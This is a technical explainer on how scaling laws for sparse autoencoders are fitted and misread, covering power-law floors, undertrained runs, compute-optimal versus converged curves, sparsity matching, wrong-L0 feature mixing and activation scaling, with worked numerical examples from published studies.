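# Methodological pitfalls in fitting scaling laws for sparse autoencoders

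## What a sparse autoencoder scaling law says

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network trained on the internal signals of another network, the subject model. It approximates each signal as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and interpretability researchers use those directions as clues to what the subject model represents. A scaling law for sparse autoencoders is a formula that relates the approximation error to the size of the dictionary or the computation used in training. Researchers get the formula by training many autoencoders of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results.

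### Activations, and why researchers take them apart

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update them. An activation is the vector for one token in its context at a chosen place in the stack, called the activation site. It has d coordinates, where d is often a few thousand. Most work on scaling uses the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Other common sites are the outputs of the attention blocks and of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the two components inside a layer.

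Single neurons are poor units for interpreting a network. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's favoured explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This can work if only a few features are present at a time. If networks do this, we should look for a set of directions that outnumber the neurons, chosen so that each activation can be rebuilt from a few of them.

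Much of the interest comes from AI safety. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the hope that knowing a model's internal workings will help people detect and control dangerous behaviour. They consider it an open question whether current methods are good enough.

### Encoding and decoding one vector

Take one activation x. The encoder computes n scores from it, one for each latent, where n is the width of the autoencoder and usually far exceeds d. An activation function then sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each surviving score by that latent's own direction and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction x̂. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a paper from OpenAI, write the older ReLU version as

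$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary directions, and the b terms are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term, averaged over many activations, is the raw error, or mean squared error (MSE). Most papers divide it by the error of always predicting the mean activation. The second term, the L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of the latent activations, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

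Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, the sparsity L0, but a count gives no gradient for training to follow, so they use an L1 penalty instead. This penalty pushes every activation toward zero, including those that should be large, which raises the error. Training can also lower the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking their activations and lengthening the decoder directions to match. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each direction at one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) later multiplied each activation by the length of its direction inside the penalty instead.

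Gao and colleagues drop the penalty. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest scores and zeroes the rest:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 .$$

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the largest scores across a whole batch of inputs, so k becomes the average number of active latents per input and some inputs can use more than others. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU for sparse autoencoders. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold below which its score counts as zero, and penalises the number of active latents directly.

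Researchers set the sparsity before training when they use TopK or BatchTopK, but with ReLU and JumpReLU they set a penalty and measure the resulting sparsity afterwards. More active latents nearly always lower the error, so an error figure means little unless the sparsity is reported with it.

### A power law with a floor

Scaling laws came to autoencoders from the study of language models, where, according to the survey by Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, most of them are sums of power-law terms. For autoencoders at a fixed sparsity the usual form is

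$$L(n) = A\,n^{-a} + B .$$

A sets the overall scale. The exponent a sets how fast the reducible error falls as the width grows, and B is the floor, the error that remains at unlimited width.

Suppose A = 3.2, a = 0.25, and each autoencoder is 16 times as wide as the last. Since 16 to the power 0.25 is 2, each increase in width halves the reducible part.

| Width n | Error if B = 0 | Error if B = 0.10 |
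|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 65,536 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

If both axes are logarithmic, the B = 0 column makes a straight line that falls with slope 0.25, because log L = log A − a log n. The other column makes a curve. Its slope is 0.18 over the first step and 0.15 over the second, and it keeps flattening as the floor makes up a larger share of the remaining error. Someone who fits a straight line to those three points gets an apparent exponent of 0.17 instead of the true 0.25. The mistake grows with extrapolation. The straight line reaches an error of 0.10 at about 63 million latents, but under the true law the error never falls that low.

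Published straight-line fits are common. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) fits L(n) = c·n^(−α), with no floor, to TopK autoencoders trained on vectors that summarise scientific abstracts. The exponents run from 0.12 to 0.18 and rise with k, so doubling the width removes 8 to 12 percent of the error. The widths span a factor of 4.5 at most, and a bend is hard to see over so short a range. In the invented example with the floor, the local slope would move only from 0.20 to 0.18 over that range, starting from 4,096 latents. The good fit reported in the paper therefore doesn't show whether the law has a floor. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fits curves at all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, but also has to leave out the floor at most layers, because only two widths were available at every layer. It calls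 the result an effective exponent and states that it understates the true one wherever a floor exists.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) offers a simple model of why the error would follow a power law. Suppose each feature is either present or absent, and adds one unit of error whenever it appears and the dictionary has no latent for it. An autoencoder with n latents then minimizes its error by representing the n most frequent features. If the i-th most frequent feature appears with probability proportional to i^(−(1+a)), the remaining error is the sum of those probabilities from n + 1 onward, which shrinks roughly as n^(−a). On this account, the exponent is a property of the subject model that measures how quickly its features become rarer with rank.

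Michaud and colleagues show that an autoencoder's error can keep falling without a matching rise in the number of features it finds. Some features may be curves or surfaces in activation space rather than single directions (a circle for the days of the week, say), and an autoencoder can keep lowering its error by tiling such a shape with more latents. Suppose the error on each feature falls as m^(−b) when m latents share it. If b is smaller than a, the total error falls as n^(−b), which is still a power law, but the number of distinct features in the dictionary grows only as n^((1+b)/(1+a)). In one simulation with a single common feature of this kind, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues don't claim that real autoencoders behave like this. Some of their toy shapes took up thousands of latents, while on others the error stopped falling early.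 But because it could happen, a lower error alone doesn't show that an autoencoder has found more features.

The floor has competing explanations too. Gao and colleagues were at first unsure whether there should be one, but including it substantially improved their fits. They suggest that activations contain some unstructured noise, on which the error falls with an exponent close to zero. Zaher and colleagues point to curvature, since approximating a curved surface with a few flat directions leaves some error. Neither explanation makes the floor, B, a strict limit. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible vector, but would be useless. It seems safer to treat a fitted floor as the part of the error that falls too slowly to notice over the widths trained.

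### Three curves that share a name

Papers report at least three different things as "the" scaling law.

The compute-optimal curve, L(C), gives the lowest error for each amount of training computation. Anthropic's interpretability team published an early one in the *Circuits Updates*, for autoencoders trained on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer. Computation there grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps, so a fixed budget allows a wider autoencoder only if it trains for fewer steps. The team tried many combinations and kept the best at each budget. They measured the whole training loss, with an L1 coefficient of 5, whereas Gao and colleagues fitted L(C) to the reconstruction error alone.

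They also doubted that L(C) is the right curve for autoencoders. People train autoencoders for their latents, whereas they train language models for their predictions and don't much care how many parameters produced them. A wider autoencoder has a looser bottleneck and reaches a low error more easily, so they considered it unfair to compare errors across widths. Their alternative is the converged curve, L(N), for which they trained each width until the error stopped improving by more than a small tolerance. It shows how well the training method can do at each width when compute is not limited.

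The joint law, L(n,k), describes the error at convergence for every combination of width and sparsity. In the arrangement that Zaher and colleagues use, it is the power law with a floor again, except that all three constants now depend on k:

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-a(k)} + B(k),$$

$$A(k) = e^{\alpha}k^{\beta_k}, \qquad a(k) = -(\beta_n + \gamma \log k), \qquad B(k) = e^{\zeta}k^{\eta}.$$

The γ term lets the exponent change with sparsity. Gao and colleagues' fit on GPT-4 gives negative values for both γ and η, so as k rises, loss falls more steeply with width and the floor gets lower. An activation site therefore has a different exponent at each k. The law fails when k approaches d, where reconstruction becomes trivial.

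### What people do with the curves

The most modest use of a scaling law is planning. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used one to plan the training of an autoencoder with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Searching for good settings at that size would have taken too much compute, so they took the number of training steps from a scaling analysis of smaller runs and extrapolated a power law for the learning rate to narrow the range they had to try.

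Researchers also use scaling laws to compare designs. Gao and colleagues plotted error against width at 128 active latents and found a steeper curve for TopK than for ReLU. If that holds, TopK's advantage grows with width, which is a much stronger claim than that TopK has lower error at one width.

Gao and colleagues found that, at k = 32, larger subject models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries (more latents) to reach the same error. Templeton and colleagues found a systematic relation between how often a concept occurs and how large a dictionary must be before it contains a feature for that concept.

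These uses require different things of the curve. For planning, it only has to predict the next run made with the same recipe, and a curve from a mediocre recipe can do that well. A claim that one design scales better, or that GPT-4 needs a certain number of latents, requires the exponent and the floor to reflect the design or the activations, which a mediocre recipe can prevent.

### Every point is a trained model

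Researchers estimate L(n) from the errors of individual autoencoders, each trained with a particular learning rate on a particular number of activations. Those errors include the effects of any faults in training. A fault that raised the error by the same proportion at every width would do little harm, since it would change A and B but not the exponent. But the usual faults get worse with width. Wide dictionaries need smaller learning rates and more training data, and they tend to have a larger share of dead latents, which never activate.

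In the invented example, suppose that the true floor is zero and the best achievable errors are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. If the middle and widest autoencoders stop training too early and fall short of their best by 0.05 and 0.075, the measured errors are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.175. A power law with a floor fits all three exactly, with the correct exponent of 0.25, but its floor of 0.10 is an artefact of the training schedule. A shortfall that grows as a power of the width instead lowers the exponent and leaves the line straight, with no bend to suggest a problem.

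This has already happened in language-model research. The first influential scaling laws favoured ever larger models, and Sengupta and colleagues recount how that view changed after later work showed that many of the large models were undertrained.

An appendix to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) notes that larger dictionaries took longer to converge. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) show how this affects a scaling curve in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with k = 32 on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, at four widths and three token budgets (a token budget is the number of activations shown during training, repeats included). Doubling the budget from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens raised explained variance only from 0.652 to 0.653 for the narrowest dictionary, but from 0.711 to 0.720 for the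 widest. Koriagin and colleagues conclude that the widest dictionary's earlier score reflected incomplete training, not the limit of the dictionary.

Subtracting their best explained variance from 1 gives the fraction of variance unexplained, and from that one can work out the apparent exponent between the narrowest and the widest dictionary at each budget:

| Token budget | Unexplained, 16k latents | Unexplained, 128k latents | Apparent exponent |
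|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 0.361 | 0.327 | 0.05 |
| 640 million | 0.348 | 0.289 | 0.09 |
| 1.28 billion | 0.347 | 0.280 | 0.10 |

The exponent doubles even though every row has the same subject model, layer, sparsity and widths. Even 0.10 is probably too low, because the widest dictionary was still improving at the largest budget.

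## Deciding what the curve measures and holding sparsity fixed

How long each autoencoder should train depends on which curve the researchers want, so they need to choose one before the first run.

### Compute-optimal or converged

The compute-optimal curve, L(C), shows how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a wider dictionary and longer training. The converged curve, L(N), measures how loss depends on dictionary size once training has converged, regardless of how much compute that takes.

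The two curves have different exponents even if every run goes perfectly. Suppose the error is a floor plus one term for limited width and another for limited training on T tokens:

$$L(n,T) = B + A\,n^{-a} + D\,T^{-b}.$$

Minimising the error at a fixed amount of computation, C = nT, gives

$$a\,A\,n^{-a} = b\,D\,T^{-b}, \qquad L - B \;\propto\; C^{-ab/(a+b)}.$$

Koriagin and colleagues fitted a law of this form to 96 BatchTopK runs, replacing T with an effective count that discounts repeated activations. They found exponents of a = 0.486 for width and b = 0.477 for T. These are far above the apparent exponents of 0.05 to 0.10 from the same experiments because the fit subtracts a large floor. If no activation repeats, the exponent of L(C) is then 0.24, half the exponent for width. About half of the reducible error at each compute budget would come from stopping training early. If we plotted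 the same compute-optimal autoencoders against width instead of compute, the exponent would be 0.486, because both terms shrink together. We therefore need to know what is on the horizontal axis to interpret a published exponent.

Gao and colleagues fitted both curves, but they call the compute-optimal approach "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. They argue that people train autoencoders for their latents, and that comparing reconstruction errors across widths unfairly favours wider dictionaries.

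L(N) and L(C) both compare errors at different widths, but only for L(C) does this unfair comparison decide which autoencoders appear on the curve, because researchers keep only the width with the lowest error at each compute budget. L(N) includes every width, so people can decide on other grounds how many latents are worth having.

In Gao and colleagues' limiting case, choosing by error leads to an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1, which reconstructs perfectly and explains nothing. Nobody will reach this limit by accident. If activations were spread evenly over all directions in d dimensions, the error at k = 1 would fall roughly as n^(−2/d), where n is the number of latents, so with d = 768 halving the error would take about 2^384 times as many latents. The milder case that Michaud and colleagues analysed seems a more realistic worry. If a common feature is a two-dimensional surface,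 the same formula gives an error that falls as 1/n, so an autoencoder can reduce its error a lot by tiling the surface with latents.

The argument for L(C) is that compute is limited. Anthropic wanted to know how much extra compute improves an autoencoder and how to allocate it, which can only be learned from a curve drawn at fixed budgets. Training to convergence can also take too much compute. Gao and colleagues left their widest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, out of their L(N) series for this reason. They say that in practice they would ideally train for some length between the compute-optimal one and convergence.

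L(C) also depends more than L(N) on the details of the optimiser. Gao and colleagues found that batch size and gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each training update) substantially affected L(C). Clipping had little effect on L(N), and batch size also had little effect once they had set the other training options well. This sensitivity hardly matters when planning the next run with the same recipe, and L(C) is the right curve for that purpose. L(N) is better for claims about the activations or an autoencoder design, provided the runs have converged.

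### Why sparsity has to match

On either curve, a difference in error between two widths tells us about width only if both autoencoders have the same number of active latents. Gao and colleagues' joint law for GPT-4 shows how much is at stake. Their published coefficients give these values:

| | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at 65,536 latents | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Error at 1,048,576 latents | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
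| Exponent a(k) | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Floor B(k) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Raising the number of active latents (k) from 32 to 128 lowers the narrower dictionary's error to 0.36, as does making that dictionary sixteen times as wide with k held at 32.

An L1 penalty doesn't fix an autoencoder's sparsity, because the penalty is the same for ten latents at strength 3 as for thirty at strength 1. Researchers who hold the coefficient λ constant while they change the width therefore let L0 drift. Anthropic reports cases in which training twice as long with half as many latents changed the MSE and the L1 term by less than 1 percent but lowered L0 by 30 percent. The two autoencoders use the same compute and have nearly the same training loss, but their errors would probably differ at equal sparsity. In Anthropic's figures for the residual stream of a four-layer transformer, raising the penalty enough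 to cut L0 by 30 percent increases the error by roughly 13 to 24 percent. If that trade-off holds here, the narrower autoencoder is clearly better.

Drift of this size can badly distort an exponent. Under the joint law above, a series held at 32 active latents has an apparent exponent of 0.081 between 65,536 and 1,048,576 latents. If the wider autoencoder ends up with 22 active latents instead, the apparent exponent drops to 0.055, and if it ends up with 42, the exponent rises to 0.099. The law describes TopK autoencoders, so these numbers are only a guide for an L1 series. The drift would not be visible in a plot of error against width.

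A constant coefficient λ doesn't produce the same L0 at different activation sites either. Anthropic scaled its activations to make λ comparable across subject models of different sizes, but with λ = 5 and 131,072 latents, L0 was still 39 on the MLP of a one-layer transformer, 70 on an MLP in a four-layer transformer, and 33 on the four-layer model's residual stream.

Comparing the whole training loss instead of the reconstruction error doesn't help. Anthropic warns that losses with different L1 coefficients are not comparable, since the coefficient is part of the loss, and doubling it raises the loss of an unchanged autoencoder. Even with a fixed coefficient, the loss combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that shrinking the active latents can lower an L1 loss even when the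 correct latents are already known, and recommends treating reconstruction and sparsity as separate endpoints. Anthropic chose the coefficient by judging which value gave the most useful features.

Koriagin and colleagues' comparison of activation functions is a good example of the trap. They trained three kinds of autoencoder with 32,000 latents on the same layer of Llama-3.1 8B, for 640 million tokens each:

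| Activation function | Active latents | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.681 |
| BatchTopK | 32 on average | 0.680 |
| JumpReLU | about 100 on average | 0.763 |

JumpReLU leads BatchTopK by 0.083 in the last column, but its autoencoder used three times as many latents per token, so that column alone doesn't show that JumpReLU is better. The lead is larger than the 0.067 that Koriagin and colleagues gained by widening a BatchTopK dictionary eightfold at their largest budget.

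We can't tell whether sparsity alone accounts for the gap. JumpReLU leaves 26 percent less variance unexplained. The GPT-4 joint law predicts a drop of 14 percent for the same change in sparsity at this width, so the activation function would explain some of the gap. But in Anthropic's four-layer residual stream, a smaller change, from 33 active latents to 82, lowered the error by 41 percent, so sparsity would explain all of it. Koriagin and colleagues agree that the difference in sparsity prevents them from crediting the activation function. They ran the comparison to see whether all three designs stop improving at the same amount of unique data, and they don't rank the designs.

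### Ways to hold sparsity fixed

The simplest remedy is to use TopK or BatchTopK and keep k the same at every width. Each run then has the target sparsity, without extra runs to find the right penalty. TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, which Gao and colleagues think is probably suboptimal. They would rather constrain the average. BatchTopK does that during training, but researchers usually replace the batch rule with a single threshold for all latents afterwards, so they should measure L0 again on the evaluation data.

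TopK autoencoders trained at one k also can't provide the points for a curve at another k, so a clean curve at a second sparsity requires a second series of runs. When Gao and colleagues changed k after training, the error kept improving for values slightly above the original k, then became much worse as k rose further. Training on two values of k at once largely fixed this but slightly raised the error at the original k.

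Designs with a sparsity penalty require training several autoencoders at each width with different penalty coefficients, plotting error against the L0 that each one reached, and reading off the error at the target L0. Gao and colleagues did this for their ReLU baselines in the comparison that found the steeper slope for TopK at 128 active latents, using straight lines between points on logarithmic axes. They swept five coefficients and four learning rates, and a full grid of those would take twenty runs per width. Zaher and colleagues used smooth cubic curves to interpolate between the sparsities of 844 JumpReLU autoencoders that Google had already released, and reported the exponent at an L0 of 50.

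Interpolation assumes that the error changes smoothly between neighbouring runs and that all of them trained equally well. It also needs runs on both sides of the target. One of Gao and colleagues' baselines, a variant of ProLU, never got above an L0 of 25 even with small penalties, so its error at an L0 of 128 could not have been interpolated. When the gaps between runs are wide, the estimate also depends on the interpolation method. Anthropic's residual-stream runs have an error of 0.163 at L0 33 and 0.095 at L0 82. Linear interpolation gives an error of 0.140 at L0 50, while interpolating on logarithmic axes gives 0.128. The difference is about as large as the gain from doubling the width in some published fits. Most of this discrepancy cancels if the gaps are the same at every width, but the gaps shift when L0 drifts.

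The last option is to fit error against n and k together, entering each run at the sparsity it actually reached. This uses every run and gives an exponent for any k in the range, but the results depend on the formula being right. The law in the previous section assumes that the exponent changes linearly with log k and that the floor is a power of k, and it has six constants to estimate. Zaher and colleagues had to leave out the floor at most layers, where they fitted four constants, and included it only at the few layers with three or more widths.

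For a new series, fixed k seems the best default because it requires the least analysis. For existing penalty-trained autoencoders, interpolation is safer than a joint fit unless the series includes many widths.

### Where the laws stop working

All of these methods need k to stay well below d, the dimension of the activations. Any d independent directions can reproduce any activation exactly, so as k approaches d, the autoencoder no longer needs to choose a few latents for each input from a large dictionary. It can learn the k directions along which the activations vary most and use them on nearly every token, much as principal component analysis does.

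Gao and colleagues looked for solutions with many dense latents in GPT-2 small (d = 768) by measuring how often the 768 most active latents fire. These solutions began to appear around k = 256 and were clear at k = 512. Many of the trends between k and error bent in the same region, and at k = 512 the error became much less sensitive to width. That makes sense if the autoencoder relies on a few hundred dense directions, because extra latents would then reduce the error little.

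Extrapolating the joint law to k = 512 would be misleading. The GPT-4 coefficients give an exponent of 0.28 there, the steepest yet, but the GPT-2 autoencoders hardly improved with width at that sparsity. A joint fit that includes such runs will also get the exponents at small k wrong, because one set of constants has to fit both regimes. The GPT-2 results suggest keeping k below about a third of d, but they come from only one subject model.

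### What a dictionary learns at the wrong L0

Holding k fixed makes a curve consistent, but researchers still have to choose which k to use. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that an autoencoder with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features. If so, k is not a free choice, though researchers commonly treat it as one by reporting the error at several sparsities and letting readers pick.

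They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. In the smallest experiment, five features each appeared 40 percent of the time, so two were present on average, and one of the five tended to appear with each of the others. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then started another autoencoder at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each mixed in a component of the feature they tended to appear with. When they made the correlations negative, the latents mixed in a negative component of that feature instead.

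This mixing can lower reconstruction error. An autoencoder with too few active latents can't represent every feature that is present, but it can estimate the missing ones from those it does represent. In a larger experiment with 50 features, 11 of them present on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an autoencoder with an L0 of 5 and compared it with one they built from the true features with the same L0. The trained autoencoder had an error of 2.73 and the one built from the true features had an error of 4.88, so choosing by error at equal sparsity would have meant rejecting the correct dictionary.

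Too high an L0 also mixed features, though many latents stayed correct, whereas too low an L0 affected all of them.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of it in the dictionary. They projected activations onto every latent's decoder direction, ranked the projections, and took the value about halfway down the ranking. Most latents are unrelated to a given input, so this value should be close to zero in a clean dictionary, while latents that mix features raise it. On the artificial data, the value was lowest at the true L0. On one layer each of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, which test whether a handful of latents can detect a known concept, also peaked near 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

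The evidence from real models is weaker than that from artificial data. For Gemma, the measure had a long, shallow minimum above an L0 of 200 rather than a sharp one, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't regard it as a perfect guide. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become cleaner while others had become more mixed, which suggests that the best sparsity differs between latents. Other tests of quality don't agree on one best value either. Gao and colleagues found that raising L0 improved their probing results up to a point but made latents harder to explain by simple patterns of tokens. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a forum post on the artificial-data result, claims that the true L0 is the only valid one. That holds for the artificial data, but these experiments don't establish it for language models.

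JumpReLU may be less sensitive than BatchTopK to a poorly chosen sparsity setting, because each latent has its own threshold. On the artificial data, its L0 ended up near the true value across a wide range of penalties. On Gemma, it did much better than BatchTopK at probing when L0 was high. This complicates matching sparsity across architectures, since forcing JumpReLU to match k = 32 for a fair comparison may move it away from the L0 it would otherwise reach.

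Much of the published work on scaling laws may use an L0 that is too low. Koriagin and colleagues cite the wrong-L0 result as their reason for fixing sparsity at k = 32, but they don't claim that 32 is the best value. A curve fitted at k = 32 still correctly describes reconstruction at that k, but part of the improvement with width may come from better mixing of correlated features, and the exponent is specific to that k. Under the GPT-4 joint law, increasing k from 32 to 200 would raise the exponent from 0.16 to 0.24.

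Researchers who want to use the curve to draw conclusions about features should therefore sweep L0 at one width first and look for the point where probing performance peaks and the projections start to rise. They should then fit the scaling law at that L0 and at whatever k they need for comparison with earlier work. If they have enough compute, they should repeat the sweep at their widest dictionary, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's language-model experiments all used dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, so we don't know whether the best L0 changes as width grows.

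## Scaling the activations and measuring the error

Even at a fixed sparsity, the reported error depends on how researchers scaled the activations before training and what they divided the error by afterwards. Some of these choices only change the units, but others change the fitted exponent or the sparsity that a given penalty produces.

### One constant, or one length for every vector

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the JumpReLU autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models and that Zaher and colleagues later analysed. It reports that the norm of an activation (the length of the vector) can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. Squared error grows with the square of the norm, so most groups rescale the activations before training. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers the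 successor release for Gemma 3, uses the same scaling as *Gemma Scope*, but other groups scale activations differently.

| | Scaling before training | Error reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Subtract from each vector the average of its own coordinates, then scale it to length 1 | MSE divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation |
| Koriagin and colleagues | Scale each vector to length 1 | Explained variance (EV) |
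| Anthropic | Multiply the whole dataset by one constant so that the mean length is √d | Normalised MSE and fraction of loss recovered |
| Lieberum and colleagues, McDougall and colleagues | Multiply all activations from a site by one constant so that the mean squared length is 1 | Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and the increase in the subject model's loss |
| Zaher and colleagues | None (they used finished autoencoders) | Each token's squared error divided by its own squared length, averaged after trimming |

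Multiplying every activation vector by the same constant changes only the units, so the vectors keep their relative lengths. Researchers can undo the scaling afterwards, as Lieberum and colleagues did by folding the constant into the autoencoder's weights so that the finished autoencoder accepts raw activations.

Scaling every vector to length 1 changes what the autoencoder learns, because it gives every token equal weight. If all vectors are instead scaled by the same constant, a token whose vector is ten times as long as another's contributes a hundred times as much squared error at the same relative error, so training favours the long vectors. Scaling to length 1 also discards each token's original length, which must be restored before a reconstruction is put back into the subject model.

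The two kinds of centring in Gao and colleagues' procedure are easy to confuse. Before training, they subtract the average of each vector's d coordinates from every coordinate of that vector. The mean activation in their denominator is a vector, the average of the activations over tokens, and the earlier subtraction does not remove it.

The same choice arises when one autoencoder takes activations from several layers, as in the crosscoders that McDougall and colleagues trained. They scale each layer separately, which makes training more stable. With one constant for all layers, the layer with the longest vectors would dominate the squared error, much as tokens with long vectors do within a layer.

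### What the scale does to a sparsity penalty

Suppose an autoencoder with decoder directions of length one reconstructs x as x̂, using latent activations z. Now multiply every input by c. The autoencoder can do equally well on the new inputs with the same directions and the same active latents, if its latent activations and offsets are all c times as large. Its loss becomes

$$c^2\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda c\,\|z\|_1 \;=\; c^2\Big(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\,\|z\|_1\Big).$$

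The factor c² in front doesn't affect which autoencoder has the lowest loss. Training on inputs c times as large with coefficient λ is therefore the same problem as training on the original inputs with coefficient λ/c. Larger activations make a fixed penalty weaker, so more latents stay active.

In Anthropic's runs on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer, doubling the coefficient from 5 to 10 cut L0 from 33 to 9 and raised the normalised error from 0.163 to 0.255. By the formula, halving the activations and keeping the coefficient at 5 would have had the same effect. Multiplying the activations by 2.5 instead would have raised L0 to 82, the same as in the run with a coefficient of 2. Raw norms vary by much more than these factors, so one coefficient applied to unscaled activations could produce almost any sparsity.

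The direction and strength of the effect depend on how the loss is written:

| Training loss | Effective coefficient when inputs grow by c |
|---|---|
| Squared error plus L1 penalty | λ/c |
| Squared error plus L0 penalty | λ/c² |
| Squared error divided by the variance of the inputs, plus L1 penalty | λc |
| Unsquared error norm plus L1 penalty | λ |

Dividing by the variance, as in the third row, removes the scale only from the error term, so larger activations make the penalty stricter. Similarly, code that averages the squared error over the d coordinates, when the formula calls for a sum, divides the error term by d and makes the penalty d times as strict.

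The coefficient λ therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how the activations were scaled. Anthropic gives 5 as a reasonable default for activations with a mean length of √d. If d is 4,096, that length is 64, and the equivalent coefficient for activations with a mean length of 1 is about 0.08.

JumpReLU autoencoders have a second setting that depends on scale, the bandwidth. This is the width of a narrow window around each latent's threshold, and training can adjust the threshold only when the latent's score falls inside that window. Lieberum and colleagues found that a bandwidth of 0.001 worked well across layers and sites for inputs with a mean squared length of 1. If the bandwidth is too wide, the autoencoders become sparse but reconstruct less well than they could. If it is too narrow, the thresholds don't train and the autoencoders don't become sparse. Making the inputs ten times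 as large has the same effect as making the window ten times as narrow.

TopK has no sparsity penalty, so the input scale can't change its sparsity, but it can still affect how well the model trains. The decoder's gradients grow with c², so larger inputs trigger gradient clipping more often, and clipping mattered for Gao and colleagues' compute-optimal curve.

### Why equal scaling does not give equal sparsity

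Anthropic kept its method of scaling activations in 2025, when it replaced ReLU with JumpReLU and the L1 penalty with a tanh-based one. But in earlier runs with that scaling, L0 varied between 33 and 70 across three sites, even though all three used an L1 coefficient of 5.

For example, suppose the dictionary directions are orthogonal and an activation has a component of size a along one of them. The latent activation z that minimises the autoencoder's loss, (a − z)² + λz, is a − λ/2 if a is larger than λ/2, and zero otherwise. The penalty therefore sets a minimum size for each component, while scaling the activations fixes only the total over all components. If λ = 0.4, a vector of length 1 with 4 components of size 0.5 activates all four latents, but one with 100 components of size 0.1 activates none.

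An L0 penalty also sets a minimum, since a latent is worth activating only if a² is larger than λ. When the mean squared length is 1, λ is the share of a typical vector's squared length that a latent must account for. Lieberum and colleagues reached an L0 of about 50 on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B with λ = 0.0006, so in this simplified picture each active latent had to explain at least 0.06 percent of the squared length.

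Adjusting the constant for each site wouldn't solve the problem either. In Anthropic's results, the four-layer transformer's MLP had 2.7 times as many active latents as the one-layer transformer's MLP at a coefficient of 2, but only 1.3 times as many at a coefficient of 10. A correction factor that matched the two at one sparsity wouldn't match them at another. Scaling narrows the range of coefficients researchers need to try at each site, but they still have to measure L0 and match it.

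McDougall and colleagues avoid much of this by penalising the squared distance between L0 and a chosen target. The target stays the same whatever the input scale, but the scale still affects how closely training approaches it, because the penalty is traded off against the squared error. The design is also convenient for a scaling series, since runs at different widths can share a target.

### Raw error, FVU and explained variance

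After training, researchers have to turn the squared errors on many tokens into one number. The simplest is the raw error. The fraction of variance unexplained divides it by the error of always predicting μ, the mean activation vector:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mu\|_2^2}, \qquad \mathrm{EV} = 1-\mathrm{FVU}.$$

An FVU of 1 means that the autoencoder does no better than a constant, and an FVU of 0 means that it reconstructs perfectly.

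For a scaling curve at one site, with one scaling and one evaluation set, raw error is perfectly good. The denominator is the same number V at every width, and

$$\frac{L(n)}{V} = \frac{A}{V}\,n^{-a} + \frac{B}{V}.$$

Dividing by V rescales the amplitude and the floor by the same factor and does not change the exponent. Koriagin and colleagues use raw error only as a check on their explained variance, because on a fixed evaluation set one is a rescaling of the other.

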